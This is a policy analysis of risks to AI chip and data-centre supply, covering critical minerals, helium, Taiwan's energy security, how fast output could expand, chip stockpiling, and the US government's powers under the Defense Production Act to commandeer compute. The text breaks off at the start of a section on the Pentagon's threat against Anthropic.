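Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers during etching, to carry other gases and to find leaks. Fortune (2026) reports that it has no effective substitute at industrial scale. A fab that runs out must stop the steps that need it. But fabs usually spend little on helium, so as long as some is still for sale, a profitable chipmaker can pay several times the normal price and outbid most other users.

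The danger is a physical shortage that outlasts the fab's stocks. A simple formula shows how long it has:

days until the stock runs out = stock in days of normal use ÷ share of normal use that is missing

A fab with 60 days' stock of a material can run for 180 days if it loses a third of its supply, but only 60 if it loses all of it. Recycling and buying from other suppliers reduce the missing share. A new supplier may not help immediately, because the fab first has to test whether the material is pure enough. If testing takes 120 days, the stock will last long enough after the partial loss but not after the total one.

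### Gallium and germanium

China refines 99% of the world's new gallium and nearly 60% of its germanium, according to the Mining.com article *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US*. China began requiring export licences for both metals in August 2023. Its *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46*, dated 3 December 2024, banned sales of both to the United States one day after Washington announced new chip controls.

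Gallium matters more to the rest of a data centre than to its processors. Gallium nitride chips convert power efficiently, and some optical links between servers use gallium arsenide lasers. Germanium goes into optical fibre, and advanced fabs mix a little of it into some transistors.

Under the restrictions, China's exports of unworked gallium fell 94% in 2025, according to *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* (Hart and Funaiole, 2026). The price outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than triple its level at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady.

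American buyers turned mainly to recycled gallium. US gallium imports rose in 2025, but they came mostly from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, which recover the metal from chipmaking waste. Those countries produce no new gallium, so the recycled metal originally came from China. Some Chinese suppliers also labelled gallium as other materials and shipped it through third countries. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) describes similar rerouting for germanium.

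China suspended its 2024 ban in November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce. The White House said that China had in effect removed all the controls it had imposed since 2023, but the Chinese notice suspended only the ban. Six months later, Hart and Funaiole found that exports had not recovered. The American manufacturer AXT reported in its results for the last quarter of 2025 that it had received no permits to ship gallium arsenide from China to the United States. A backlog of applications could explain some of the delay, but after six months it is more likely that Beijing was deliberately keeping supply short.

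Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 China extended the suspension of its ban on exporting critical minerals until 27 January 2027. The ban was therefore on hold in December 2026, but exporters still needed licences. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China still prohibited sales to American military users or for military purposes.

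The US Geological Survey estimated that losing both metals could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01% of GDP, with about half of the loss in the semiconductor sector. The figure probably understates the harm to the military, because gallium is much harder to replace in radar than in power supplies, where silicon parts can do the same job less efficiently.

### Rare earths

In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements and magnets made from them, whatever the destination. Under a much broader rule announced on 9 October, foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export goods containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare earths, even goods made outside China, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). The rule could have covered chipmaking machines built in the Netherlands,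 Japan or the United States.

Fabs use rare earths mostly in their equipment. The motors in chipmaking machines contain rare earth magnets, and yttrium compounds protect the inside of etching chambers from plasma. A shortage would probably delay new machines and spare parts before it stopped existing production lines, so it would do more harm to plans for new fabs than to output in the first months.

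China's rare earth exports fell for three months in a row before rising 75% between September and October 2025. The recovery came from Chinese suppliers, so it does not show that buyers had found replacements. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China's export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

China suspended the October rules in November 2025. It has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licensing system remains in force. Japan, which supplies much of the world's chipmaking equipment and materials, may be in a worse position than the United States. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* notes that Beijing had not made clear whether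 it would ease its rare earth restrictions on Japan.

### The older chips in the Nexperia dispute

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips, such as transistors and diodes, for cars and other electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia's European fabs made wafers, but about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

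In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia because it feared that the company's owner would move operations to China. China stopped exports of the company's finished chips on 4 October. Carmakers soon faced shortages and delays, Jacobs reports in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*. China let some exports resume in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month.

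The company's European and Chinese sides then tried to operate without each other. The European side stopped sending wafers to China, saying that the Chinese side had not paid for them. By March 2026, the Chinese side had begun producing chips on 12-inch wafers independently, according to Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026). The European side expanded its plants outside China and expected deliveries to return to normal gradually during 2026. The Chinese side disclosed a plan that set a target of sourcing 90% of production outside China by mid-2026.

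The dispute is still in court. Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May 2026, seeking 8 billion yuan and the return of its control of Nexperia. In November an Amsterdam court ordered it to withdraw those claims or risk penalties of up to €300 million, and Wingtech said it would appeal, Yicai Global reports. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants.

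AI servers also contain many simple chips, so a wider Chinese export ban on older chips could delay servers even when their processors are ready. Server makers would probably cope better than carmakers did, because they can pay far more for a missing diode, which costs almost nothing compared with the server, and several other companies make similar parts. But even in this fairly easy case, Nexperia needed many months to rearrange its production.

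### The Hormuz crisis

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. The closure blocked about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG). Qatar, which separates helium from its natural gas, also supplied about 30% of the world's helium.

Qatar halted LNG production in early March after drone attacks. Missiles then damaged about 17% of its capacity, and its energy minister expects repairs to take about three years. Business Today's *LNG traffic through Hormuz returns, but remains 80% below pre war levels* (2026) reports that Qatar exported 18 LNG cargoes in the first six months of the war, down from 509 in the same months of 2025. By November its loadings had recovered to around half the pre-war level, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up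 to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026).

Some forecasts for the chip industry were alarming. In mid-March, Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* said Taiwan's chip industry was days from being crippled, but also said Taiwan had secured fuel until mid-May. Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, warned that helium shortages would start to have an effect within weeks. Marko Papic of BCA Research expected a severe hit to chip production if the strait stayed closed for another month, according to Female Invest's *How the Iran war could derail the AI boom* (2026).

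None of this had happened by early summer. Helium spot prices rose by about 50% in the first weeks of the war, according to Gas Processing News' *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain* (2026), but most buyers have long-term contracts. South Korea's chip exports reached a record $32.8 billion in March. Ten weeks into the war, Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, found no measurable effect on chip sales or production. Morningstar's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* attributes this to a wide choice of suppliers, underground storage and stocks at the fabs. Caixin Global (2026) had been more accurate in March, when it expected higher prices but no complete outage.

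Chipmakers use 24% of the world's helium, according to one estimate cited in Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). If a third of world supply disappeared and chipmakers outbid everyone else, they could keep their full supply, and all other users would have to cut their consumption by roughly 44%. Olson's argument about inessential uses fits helium well, since some of it goes into party balloons.

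The shock was still serious for some countries. China and South Korea had each bought more than half of their helium from Qatar, according to QFC's *Helium under pressure* (2026). This Qatari analysis warned of real constraints on chipmaking if the disruption lasted through the summer, and the disruption to gas supplies did last that long. The evidence that fabs escaped harm comes mostly from May and June, so it is a weaker guide to the autumn.

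Higher gas prices were easier for chipmakers to absorb. Epoch AI calculates that TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, under 3% of its revenue. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Even if TSMC's electricity price had risen as much, the company would have paid only about $2 billion more, and its operating margin is above 50%. Epoch AI thinks power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs.

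For these reasons, Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that even a long closure would probably not derail the growth of AI compute. It expected more trouble for planned data centres in Europe and Asia, and for AI companies that rely on Gulf investors. American data centres had cheap domestic gas because US export terminals were already full and could not ship more to foreign buyers. Epoch AI called its conclusions tentative and its research quick, but events have so far supported the judgement on chip production. The effect on planned data centres is harder to measure, because nobody knows which projects would have gone ahead with cheaper power.

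### Taiwan's 11 days of gas

Gas generated nearly 48% of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, and about a third of the island's LNG came from Qatar, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Iran war tests Taiwan's energy resilience*. Without the Qatari supply, Taiwan's 11 days of stock could cover the shortfall for about 33 days. Taiwan therefore needed replacement cargoes within about a month, and it got them, partly from Australia and the United States.

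Taiwan's economy minister said a major energy-producing country had offered to cover all of the island's gas needs. Income Magazine's *Taiwanul afirmă că are garanţii pentru aprovizionarea cu GNL* reports that the state oil company CPC signed a new contract for 1.2 million tonnes of American LNG a year. Taiwan imports more than 20 million tonnes a year, so the contract replaces only a small part of the Qatari supply. Chuang's *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (2026) reports that the government brought forward its winter energy planning in late July, after the fighting spread to the Red Sea, though supply was still stable.

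Poorer buyers had a harder time. Semafor's *LNG shipments start moving through Hormuz in long road to recovery* (2026) reports that Pakistan and Bangladesh spent about $1.9 billion replacing cancelled Qatari LNG cargoes, more than double what the originals would have cost.

A blockade would be far more dangerous, because Taiwan could not import gas at any price. Its gas stock would last 11 days at normal use. The fabs could run for longer if the government cut off other electricity customers, since TSMC uses almost 10% of Taiwan's electricity and about 52% of that electricity comes from sources other than gas. But Taiwan also imports its coal, and a damaged or unstable grid could stop the fabs much sooner.

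In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, warned that the world economy would suffer more than in the Great Depression if China cut off all of Taiwan's energy. He said that a fab that stops usually needs at least 90 days to return to normal, according to the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media. At 2026 rates, losing Taiwan's output for 90 days would mean about 8.5 million H100e fewer new AI chips, even if the power cut lasted only a few days.

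Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs dismissed the warning as inaccurate or speculative. It said earthquakes and typhoons had stopped hardly any fab for more than a day in the past 25 years. It also said that oil and gas stocks were above the legal minimum and that Taiwan bought its fuel from many countries, United Daily News reports.

The ministry's reply does not really answer Gelsinger, because earthquakes leave Taiwan's ports open and buying from many countries does not help if no tanker can get through. His comparison with the Great Depression still looks exaggerated. World output fell by roughly 15% between 1929 and 1932, a much larger loss than Bloomberg Economics expects even from a war over Taiwan.

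Taiwan's chipmakers seem more worried than the ministry. In April their trade association, chaired by a TSMC executive, asked the government to build strategic reserves of LNG and helium. Taiwan had no strategic helium reserve at the time, according to VnEconomy's *Ngành chip Đài Loan kêu gọi tích trữ helium, LNG* (2026). The association also backed restarting nuclear power plants, and the government has begun the procedure for two of them. A reactor can run for more than a year on one load of fuel, so nuclear power would help far more in a blockade than another gas contract would.

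### What buyers could replace within months

| Input | Supply at risk | How buyers coped | Replaced within months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | About 30% of world supply | Other suppliers and stocks | Yes |
| Taiwan's LNG | About a third of imports | Australian and American cargoes | Yes |
| Nexperia's chips | Up to 70% of its shipments | Partial resumption, then new production on both sides | Partly |
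| Germanium | Direct Chinese sales to the United States | Shipments through third countries | Partly |
| Gallium | Nearly all new supply | Recycling and some smuggling | No |
| Rare earths | Most processing, especially of heavy rare earths | Chinese licences | No |

Like helium, neon is a gas that chipmakers need and could lose access to. DUV lithography lasers use it, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted its supply in 2022. Chipmakers coped by recycling neon, stockpiling it and making greater use of EUV machines, according to RealClearWire (2026). Recycling and stockpiles probably helped more than EUV, because even the most advanced fabs still print many layers with DUV.

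The largest supplier's share of production explains much of the difference. Producers elsewhere still had 70% of the market when Qatar's helium supply stopped, but when China withheld gallium, other countries accounted for only about 1% of new production, and scrap could not make up the shortfall. New Pentagon-backed gallium plants will probably not reach full output before mid-2027.

Stockpiling gallium would have been cheap in early 2025. The world uses less than 1,000 tonnes a year, so a full year's supply for every user would have cost about $600 million at the prices of the time. By April 2026 the same amount would have cost up to $1.85 billion, and large government purchases would have made the shortage worse. The United States has set up a $12 billion programme, Project Vault, to stockpile strategic minerals.

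## How fast could chip output and data centres be expanded in a crisis?

If a government ordered more AI chips on the first day of a crisis, almost none of them would be finished within three months and few would be running in data centres within six. After that, foundries could make fewer phone chips and raise AI chip output by perhaps a fifth. Any larger expansion would need new fabs and new power supplies, which usually take two years or more. These estimates assume that Taiwan's fabs keep running and materials keep arriving.

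| Option | Time until the extra chips are ready | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect finished chips | Days to weeks | Other buyers lose them |
| Release stockpiled chips | Days to weeks | Governments hold few or none |
| Package stockpiled dies and memory | About two months | Packaging capacity |
| Switch fab lines from phone chips to AI chips | Three to four months at TSMC, about eight at SMIC | Memory and packaging |
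| Install more machines in an existing fab | One to two years | Clean-room space and machine deliveries |
| Build a fab | Two to four years | Construction, machines and engineers |
| Develop a new process node and build fabs for it | Five to seven years | Research |

Redirecting finished chips is the fastest option, but it would help the United States least. It already receives 78% of the world's new AI compute, so even taking every other country's share would increase its deliveries by only 28% (100 ÷ 78 ≈ 1.28). A smaller state could increase its deliveries by a far larger percentage if the United States agreed to give up some of its chips.

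### Why new orders arrive late

A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps, because machines print, etch and coat dozens of layers one after another. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that TSMC takes about three months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged chip, and SMIC about eight months. SMIC's repeated DUV exposures probably explain part of the difference. For AI chips, Epoch AI assumes that the foundry makes the dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipment. A fab can rush a few wafers by moving them to the front of every queue, but this delays the others.

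If a fab produces at a steady rate, the share of its wartime output that comes from wafers started after the war began is:

share = (length of war − production time) ÷ length of war

| Length of war | TSMC (3 months) | SMIC (8 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% |
| 12 months | 75% | 33% |
| 24 months | 88% | 67% |

The chips then have to go into servers and data centres. If that takes another two months, only 17% of the TSMC chips installed during a six-month war would come from wafers started after it began.

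The effect on total compute is even smaller. The world had about 31 million H100e in mid-2026 and was making about 35 million a year. Six months of normal deliveries would bring the total to about 48 million, of which only 2.9 million, or 6%, would come from wafers started after the first day. If foundries started a fifth more AI wafers from the first day, the total would be about 1% higher. Both sides would therefore fight a six-month war almost entirely with chips already installed or in production when it began.

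### Switching from phones to AI chips

In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging, but only about 12% of the dies made at 3 to 5 nanometres, according to Epoch AI. Most of the other dies went into phones, PCs and network equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding the companies that make those products, but could get more memory or packaging only if new capacity was built.

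That reserve of wafers is shrinking quickly. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures are much higher than Epoch AI's, partly because they cover only the 3-nanometre node, to which AI chips are now moving, and also include the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers.

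Products other than AI chips probably used between 30% and 40% of TSMC's capacity across all its advanced nodes in 2026, by a rough estimate from the company's accounts. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reports that phones brought in 22% of its revenue and that nodes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 77% of its wafer revenue. If nearly all the phone chips came from those nodes, phones accounted for about 29% of advanced production by value. Including PC processors, which TSMC reports together with AI chips, would raise the non-AI share.

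The same machines can make phone chips and AI chips. Each design needs its own masks, the plates whose patterns a lithography machine projects onto the wafer. To make more of a chip already in production at the same node, the fab needs at most extra copies of its masks. Moving a design to another node or foundry takes much longer.

Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre phone wafers planned for 2026 would let TSMC make about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin chips. Each Rubin counts as nearly 9 H100e, so the gain would be about 6 million H100e a year, or 18% of world output. That is only about six Rubins per wafer, compared with the 14 Blackwells estimated earlier for Arizona. One reason may be that every Rubin also needs processors and network chips made on the same lines.

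Those Rubins would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% cut in sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand, measured in bits. But HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the same wafers would provide extra HBM equal to only 20% to 27% of that demand. That would be roughly enough for the extra Rubins, provided memory makers had the equipment to stack the dies. Ordinary memory has become so profitable that they have little reason to switch to HBM unless customers pay more for it or a government orders it.

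Packaging might be the harder limit. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* reports that TrendForce expects a severe packaging shortage to ease only slightly by 2027, even though TSMC plans to expand CoWoS capacity by over 60%. Chiam and colleagues are more optimistic, but they say that TSMC plans its packaging capacity to match the wafers it expects to make. Either way, TSMC is unlikely to have much spare packaging capacity for a sudden 18% increase. Outside firms such as Amkor already take some of the overflow and could probably take more.

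### Adding machines and building fabs

TSMC is already converting 5-nanometre machines in Taiwan to 3-nanometre production, and it can move some work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. But its 3-nanometre fabs are full, and Chiam and colleagues report that it has no clean-room space for more machines. TSMC will therefore not be able to meet demand for about two years, even if customers offer to pay more.

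A fab can start production sooner if its building is ready. United Daily News reports that in October 2026 TSMC was installing machines in its second Arizona fab and expected to begin production in the third quarter of 2027. But TSMC had ordered those machines long before. EUV machines usually take a year or more to arrive, so a government that ordered them only once a crisis had started would have to wait much longer.

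Constructing a new building adds a year or two. TSMC took about three and a half years to get from starting work on its first Arizona fab, in April 2021, to volume production there in late 2024. It expects another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, which it announced in October 2026, to begin production in the first half of 2028. Once production begins, a new fab takes about a year to reach full output, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors there are "no shortcuts", and developing a new process, building the fabs and raising output takes five to seven years in all.

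The most useful new fabs in a crisis would be those already half built. TSMC had about 20 plants under construction in October, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). Many are in Taiwan, so they would be of little use in a war over the island.

### Why chips are harder than rubber

American synthetic rubber is probably the best-known case of a country replacing a lost import in wartime. Before 1942 the United States got about 90% of its rubber from South-East Asia, which Japan then conquered. The government paid for about 50 plants, and rival companies shared their patents. Synthetic rubber output rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 tons in 1944.

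Less than 30,000 tons of that rubber was made in 1942, the first year. Meanwhile, the country relied on a stockpile of about a million tons, enough for some 20 months at the normal rate of use of 600,000 tons a year. It also rationed tyres and petrol and lowered speed limits to save rubber.

Chipmaking lacks several of the conditions that made the wartime expansion of synthetic rubber possible. American companies could build rubber plants with the kinds of equipment they already used for oil and chemicals, and the raw materials came from domestic petroleum and grain. A new leading-edge fab needs ASML's EUV machines and engineers with years of experience of the process. An AI chip also loses much of its military value if a rival has far more computing power, whereas rubber made in 1944 was just as useful even if an enemy had a better kind.

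The chip industry also has less slack than the American economy had in 1940, when millions of people were out of work. The four largest American designers more than doubled their spending on chip components between 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. At the recent pace, worldwide sales of computing power would grow nearly 16-fold in three years. Emergency orders could change who gets the chips, but the industry is already expanding so fast that they could hardly make it expand much faster.

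### Is it worth stockpiling AI chips?

A government reserve of finished AI chips would be the fastest source of extra compute, but detailed proposals for one are hard to find. The obvious objection is cost. A reserve of 1 million H100e, or ten days of world production at 2026 rates, would cost about $18 billion at the price implied by the Supermicro smuggling case (about $18,000 per H100e).

The reserve would also lose importance quickly. If the world's stock of compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a reserve that held 5% of it would hold 2% after one year and 0.8% after two. The government could sell the old chips and buy new ones every year, but it would lose money each time.

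A reserve would be worth much more if Taiwan's production stopped. Factories outside Taiwan and China might still make 1.8 million H100e a year, so a reserve of one million H100e would equal nearly seven months of their output. Older chips also remain useful when supply is short. Chiam and colleagues found in March 2026 that rental prices for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100's generation, were still rising even though the chips were almost two generations old.

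But the same shortage makes it expensive to leave chips in a warehouse. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre full of Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month. Storing that many chips would mean giving up more than $2 billion a year. A government would usually do better to let companies use the chips and arrange in advance to take them over in a crisis.

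A small reserve of spares is easier to justify. If 7.5% of installed chips fail each year, the United States would need about 1.65 million H100e to replace a year's losses from its stock of 22 million. Another option is to stockpile high-bandwidth memory, because different chips can often use the same type and it makes up about two thirds of a chip's component cost. Huawei's stockpiles of foreign memory and dies supported most of its production for two years. Dies are less flexible than memory because each fits only one chip design.

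### How long does a data centre take?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. They conclude that time to power, meaning how soon the site can run its chips, matters more than any other cost they considered. A one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, while doubling the electricity price costs it $441 million.

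These figures measure commercial returns and depend on uncertain assumptions about future demand. In a war, money would matter less and time more, so the conclusion probably holds even more strongly.

| Country | Months from approval to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The estimates exclude early planning and permits, and a site of this size needs roughly another year to reach full capacity. The figure for the Emirates also does not account for the war with Iran. Timelines vary widely between projects. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 megawatts running in 13 months, while the American company Colt took six years to open a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai after it bought the land.

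Most of the delay in expanding data centres comes from waiting for electricity. In the United States, a new data centre typically waits one to three years for a grid connection, and up to seven in northern Virginia. Large transformers ordered in North America take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. New power plants take even longer. Those seeking a grid connection in 2024 faced a median wait of 30 months for approval and another 35 months before they began operating.

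Many American companies avoid the queue by installing gas turbines on site, which usually takes one to two years. But large turbines now take two to three years or more to deliver, and GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, has sold all it can make through 2028. CSIS, another Washington think tank, puts lead times at six to seven years.

Comparable build times for China do not seem to be public. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, and that its government can override local objections and speed up permits. So in a crisis, the main limit on expansion would probably be chip supply in China and electricity in the United States.

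The 700,000 Rubin chips from converted phone-chip production lines, for example, would need at least 1.4 gigawatts, nearly ten times as much as the first phase of the Abilene data centre. Operators could avoid the delay by replacing old chips in existing data centres with new ones. A Blackwell does roughly 1.5 times as much computing per watt as an H100, and a Rubin does more. But many older buildings lack the liquid cooling that the newest systems need.

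### Would weapons factories compete for the electricity?

War production would need little energy. CSIS's *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base*, published in March 2026, estimates that making the materials for American weapons in a five-year war in the Indo-Pacific would take 17.4 petajoules a year. That is five times the peacetime level but less than 0.02% of American energy use. The researchers broke each weapon down into metals, composites and electronics, then multiplied the weight of each by the energy needed to produce it.

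The CSIS estimate of 17.4 petajoules averages about 550 megawatts over a year, which is roughly what 275,000 current AI chips draw with their cooling and other equipment. Some of that energy would come from gas or coal burned directly in factories. CSIS acknowledges that the estimate is too low because it leaves out many weapons and the energy used in assembly. Even a figure ten times higher would be small for the country as a whole.

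The difficulty is greatest where planned data centres would share a regional grid with metal and chip plants. PJM, the grid that serves 13 states from the Midwest to the mid-Atlantic, has 55% of American titanium capacity and half of aluminium capacity. Developers plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centres there, equal to about 30% of the grid's peak load in summer 2025. Texas has almost a third of American chipmaking capacity and 163 gigawatts of planned data centres. When a winter storm struck Texas in February 2021, Samsung, NXP and Infineon had to shut their fabs there to save power for homes, and lost weeks of production.

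The American Gas Foundation supported the study, which recommends faster permits for pipelines and power plants, but its historical comparison is still useful. Power shortages held back American steel and chemical plants in the First World War. Before the Second World War, the government surveyed generating capacity, decided where new power plants could go and made utilities share electricity. Electricity demand rose 68% between 1939 and 1945, but shortages did not hold up war production.

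Plans for data centres also overstate future demand, because developers often apply for power in several places for the same project. One utility in Ohio had requests for more than 30 gigawatts. These fell to 13 gigawatts when it made developers pay for studies, and developers signed contracts for only 5.6 gigawatts under its new terms (Sofi, 2026, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*).

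### Political limits

In April 2026 President Trump declared grid equipment and large energy projects essential to national defence. Less than three months later, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, halted new hyperscale data centres for a year so that residents would not pay for power lines to serve projects that might never open. In August Pennsylvania removed data centres from its fast-track permit programme and required developers to commit to paying for the infrastructure they need.

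Sofi argues that disputes over who pays have become a separate cause of delay. Federal regulators oversee wholesale electricity markets, while states control retail prices and local networks, so Washington can speed up one part of a project while a state slows another. Voter anger over data centres had also become an issue in Ohio's Senate race by August.

These disputes are weaker evidence about what would happen in a war, when voters and governors might accept projects they now oppose. But a crisis could begin with little warning, and sites that states had delayed would not be ready. Even if the federal government overrode a state's moratorium on the first day of a war, a data centre approved that day would typically take about two years to start operating.

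## How could a government take control of compute that companies own?

The US government could probably make cloud companies prioritise its work within days or weeks, under a law it uses hundreds of thousands of times a year. Taking over chips that companies keep for their own products would be slower and could be challenged in court. Companies own most AI compute and have promised much of it to customers, so either step would disrupt private contracts. China's government has broader powers, but over much less compute.

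### What the Defense Production Act allows

A US president who wanted to seize data centres outright would probably need a new law. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and three of its seven original titles still apply (Baker 2021, *A DPA for the 21st Century*). The title on seizing private property lapsed in 1953. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not take over steel mills without authority from Congress.

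Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill government orders before their other orders. An official marks a contract as a priority order, and the supplier must pass that priority on to its own suppliers. The Defense Department alone uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year, according to Baker. The Act also protects companies from claims for damages if a priority order makes them break another contract, as it might at a fully booked data centre.

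Title I also gives the president stronger powers to require a capable company to accept a contract and to allocate materials, services and facilities. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has hardly used it since (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs. The wording that Baker quotes requires these findings only for civilian distribution, though some summaries of the Act say every use of Title I requires them. The Pentagon could hardly place 300,000 orders a year if each one needed a presidential finding.

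Title III pays for new capacity through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. In April 2026 President Trump used it to support natural gas pipelines, processing and storage, among other energy projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). These projects could bring electricity to data centres sooner, but they give the government no claim on the chips in those data centres.

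The government could also use Title III to buy chips, but the standing fund for such purchases can carry over at most $750 million from year to year. At about $18,000 per H100e, the price implied by the Supermicro smuggling case, that would buy roughly 42,000 H100e, or 0.2% of the American stock. Congress would have to provide far more money for the government to buy a significant share.

Title VII contains the supporting powers. The government can demand information from companies, which would help it find out who has chips and what they use them for. It can also recruit executives as unpaid advisers and let competitors plan together without breaking antitrust law. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Trump used this last power for munitions in June 2026. A similar agreement among cloud companies could settle in advance which customers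 would lose capacity first.

### An expiry date of 11 December

Most of these powers expire on 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date from 30 September to 11 December. Trump signed the stopgap spending law containing the extension in early September, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026).

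On 3 December, Congress was still negotiating a package of spending and defence bills that could include another extension (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026).

The Act has lapsed during a crisis before. Congress let it expire in 1990, so it was not in force during the Gulf War (Mehra 2025, *Executive Orders on AI*). President George H. W. Bush replaced some of its powers with an executive order based on older laws about supplying articles and materials to the armed forces. Those laws would be harder to apply to cloud services.

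A House bill would extend the Act to September 2031 but limit the use of Title I to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. The new condition would probably not delay a wartime order much, since the president can declare a national emergency himself.

### Can a priority order cover cloud services?

The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, both physical and "cyber-based". In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, Dodge (2024) argues that AI chips and cloud computing fit this definition comfortably. He proposes that the government use Title III to buy chips for a public cloud and Title I to get them ahead of other buyers. Baker suggests that the government could also give itself priority access to existing cloud services in a crisis.

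Mehra reads the Act much more narrowly. She argues that Congress meant it for producing, stockpiling and acquiring tangible goods in crises with a direct link to defence. On her reading, President Biden exceeded his powers when he used the Act in 2022 to speed up the supply of baby formula, and again in 2023 when he required AI developers to report on their models.

Title I also mentions services and facilities, which is hard to reconcile with Mehra's view that it covers only tangible goods. Rozenshtein considers priority access to existing software and IT services well established. Mehra's objection about the link to defence is stronger, but it would matter little if the armed forces needed the computing for a war. A priority order for ordinary cloud services would therefore very likely be lawful in wartime.

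Other demands would be harder to defend. By default, a company can refuse a priority order for a service it does not supply. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle rent out computing power, but Meta has built its data centres mainly for its own products. To use Meta's chips, the government might have to rely on the allocation power.

| Demand | Power needed | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| Run government work first on a rented cloud service | Priority order | Strong |
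| Make a cloud company accept the government as a new customer | Compelled contract | Fairly strong for a service it already sells |
| Use chips that a company keeps for its own products | Allocation | Largely untested |
| Make a company retrain its AI model | Compelled contract or allocation | Doubtful |

Refusing an order is a crime, so a company that disagreed would probably obey under protest and ask a court to suspend the order. Baker notes that there have been surprisingly few lawsuits over the Act, most of them in the 1950s. Judges would therefore have few precedents, but in a war they would probably hesitate to suspend an order that the armed forces described as urgent.

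### The threat against Anthropic

The issue in the last row of the table arose in February 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by 27 February.

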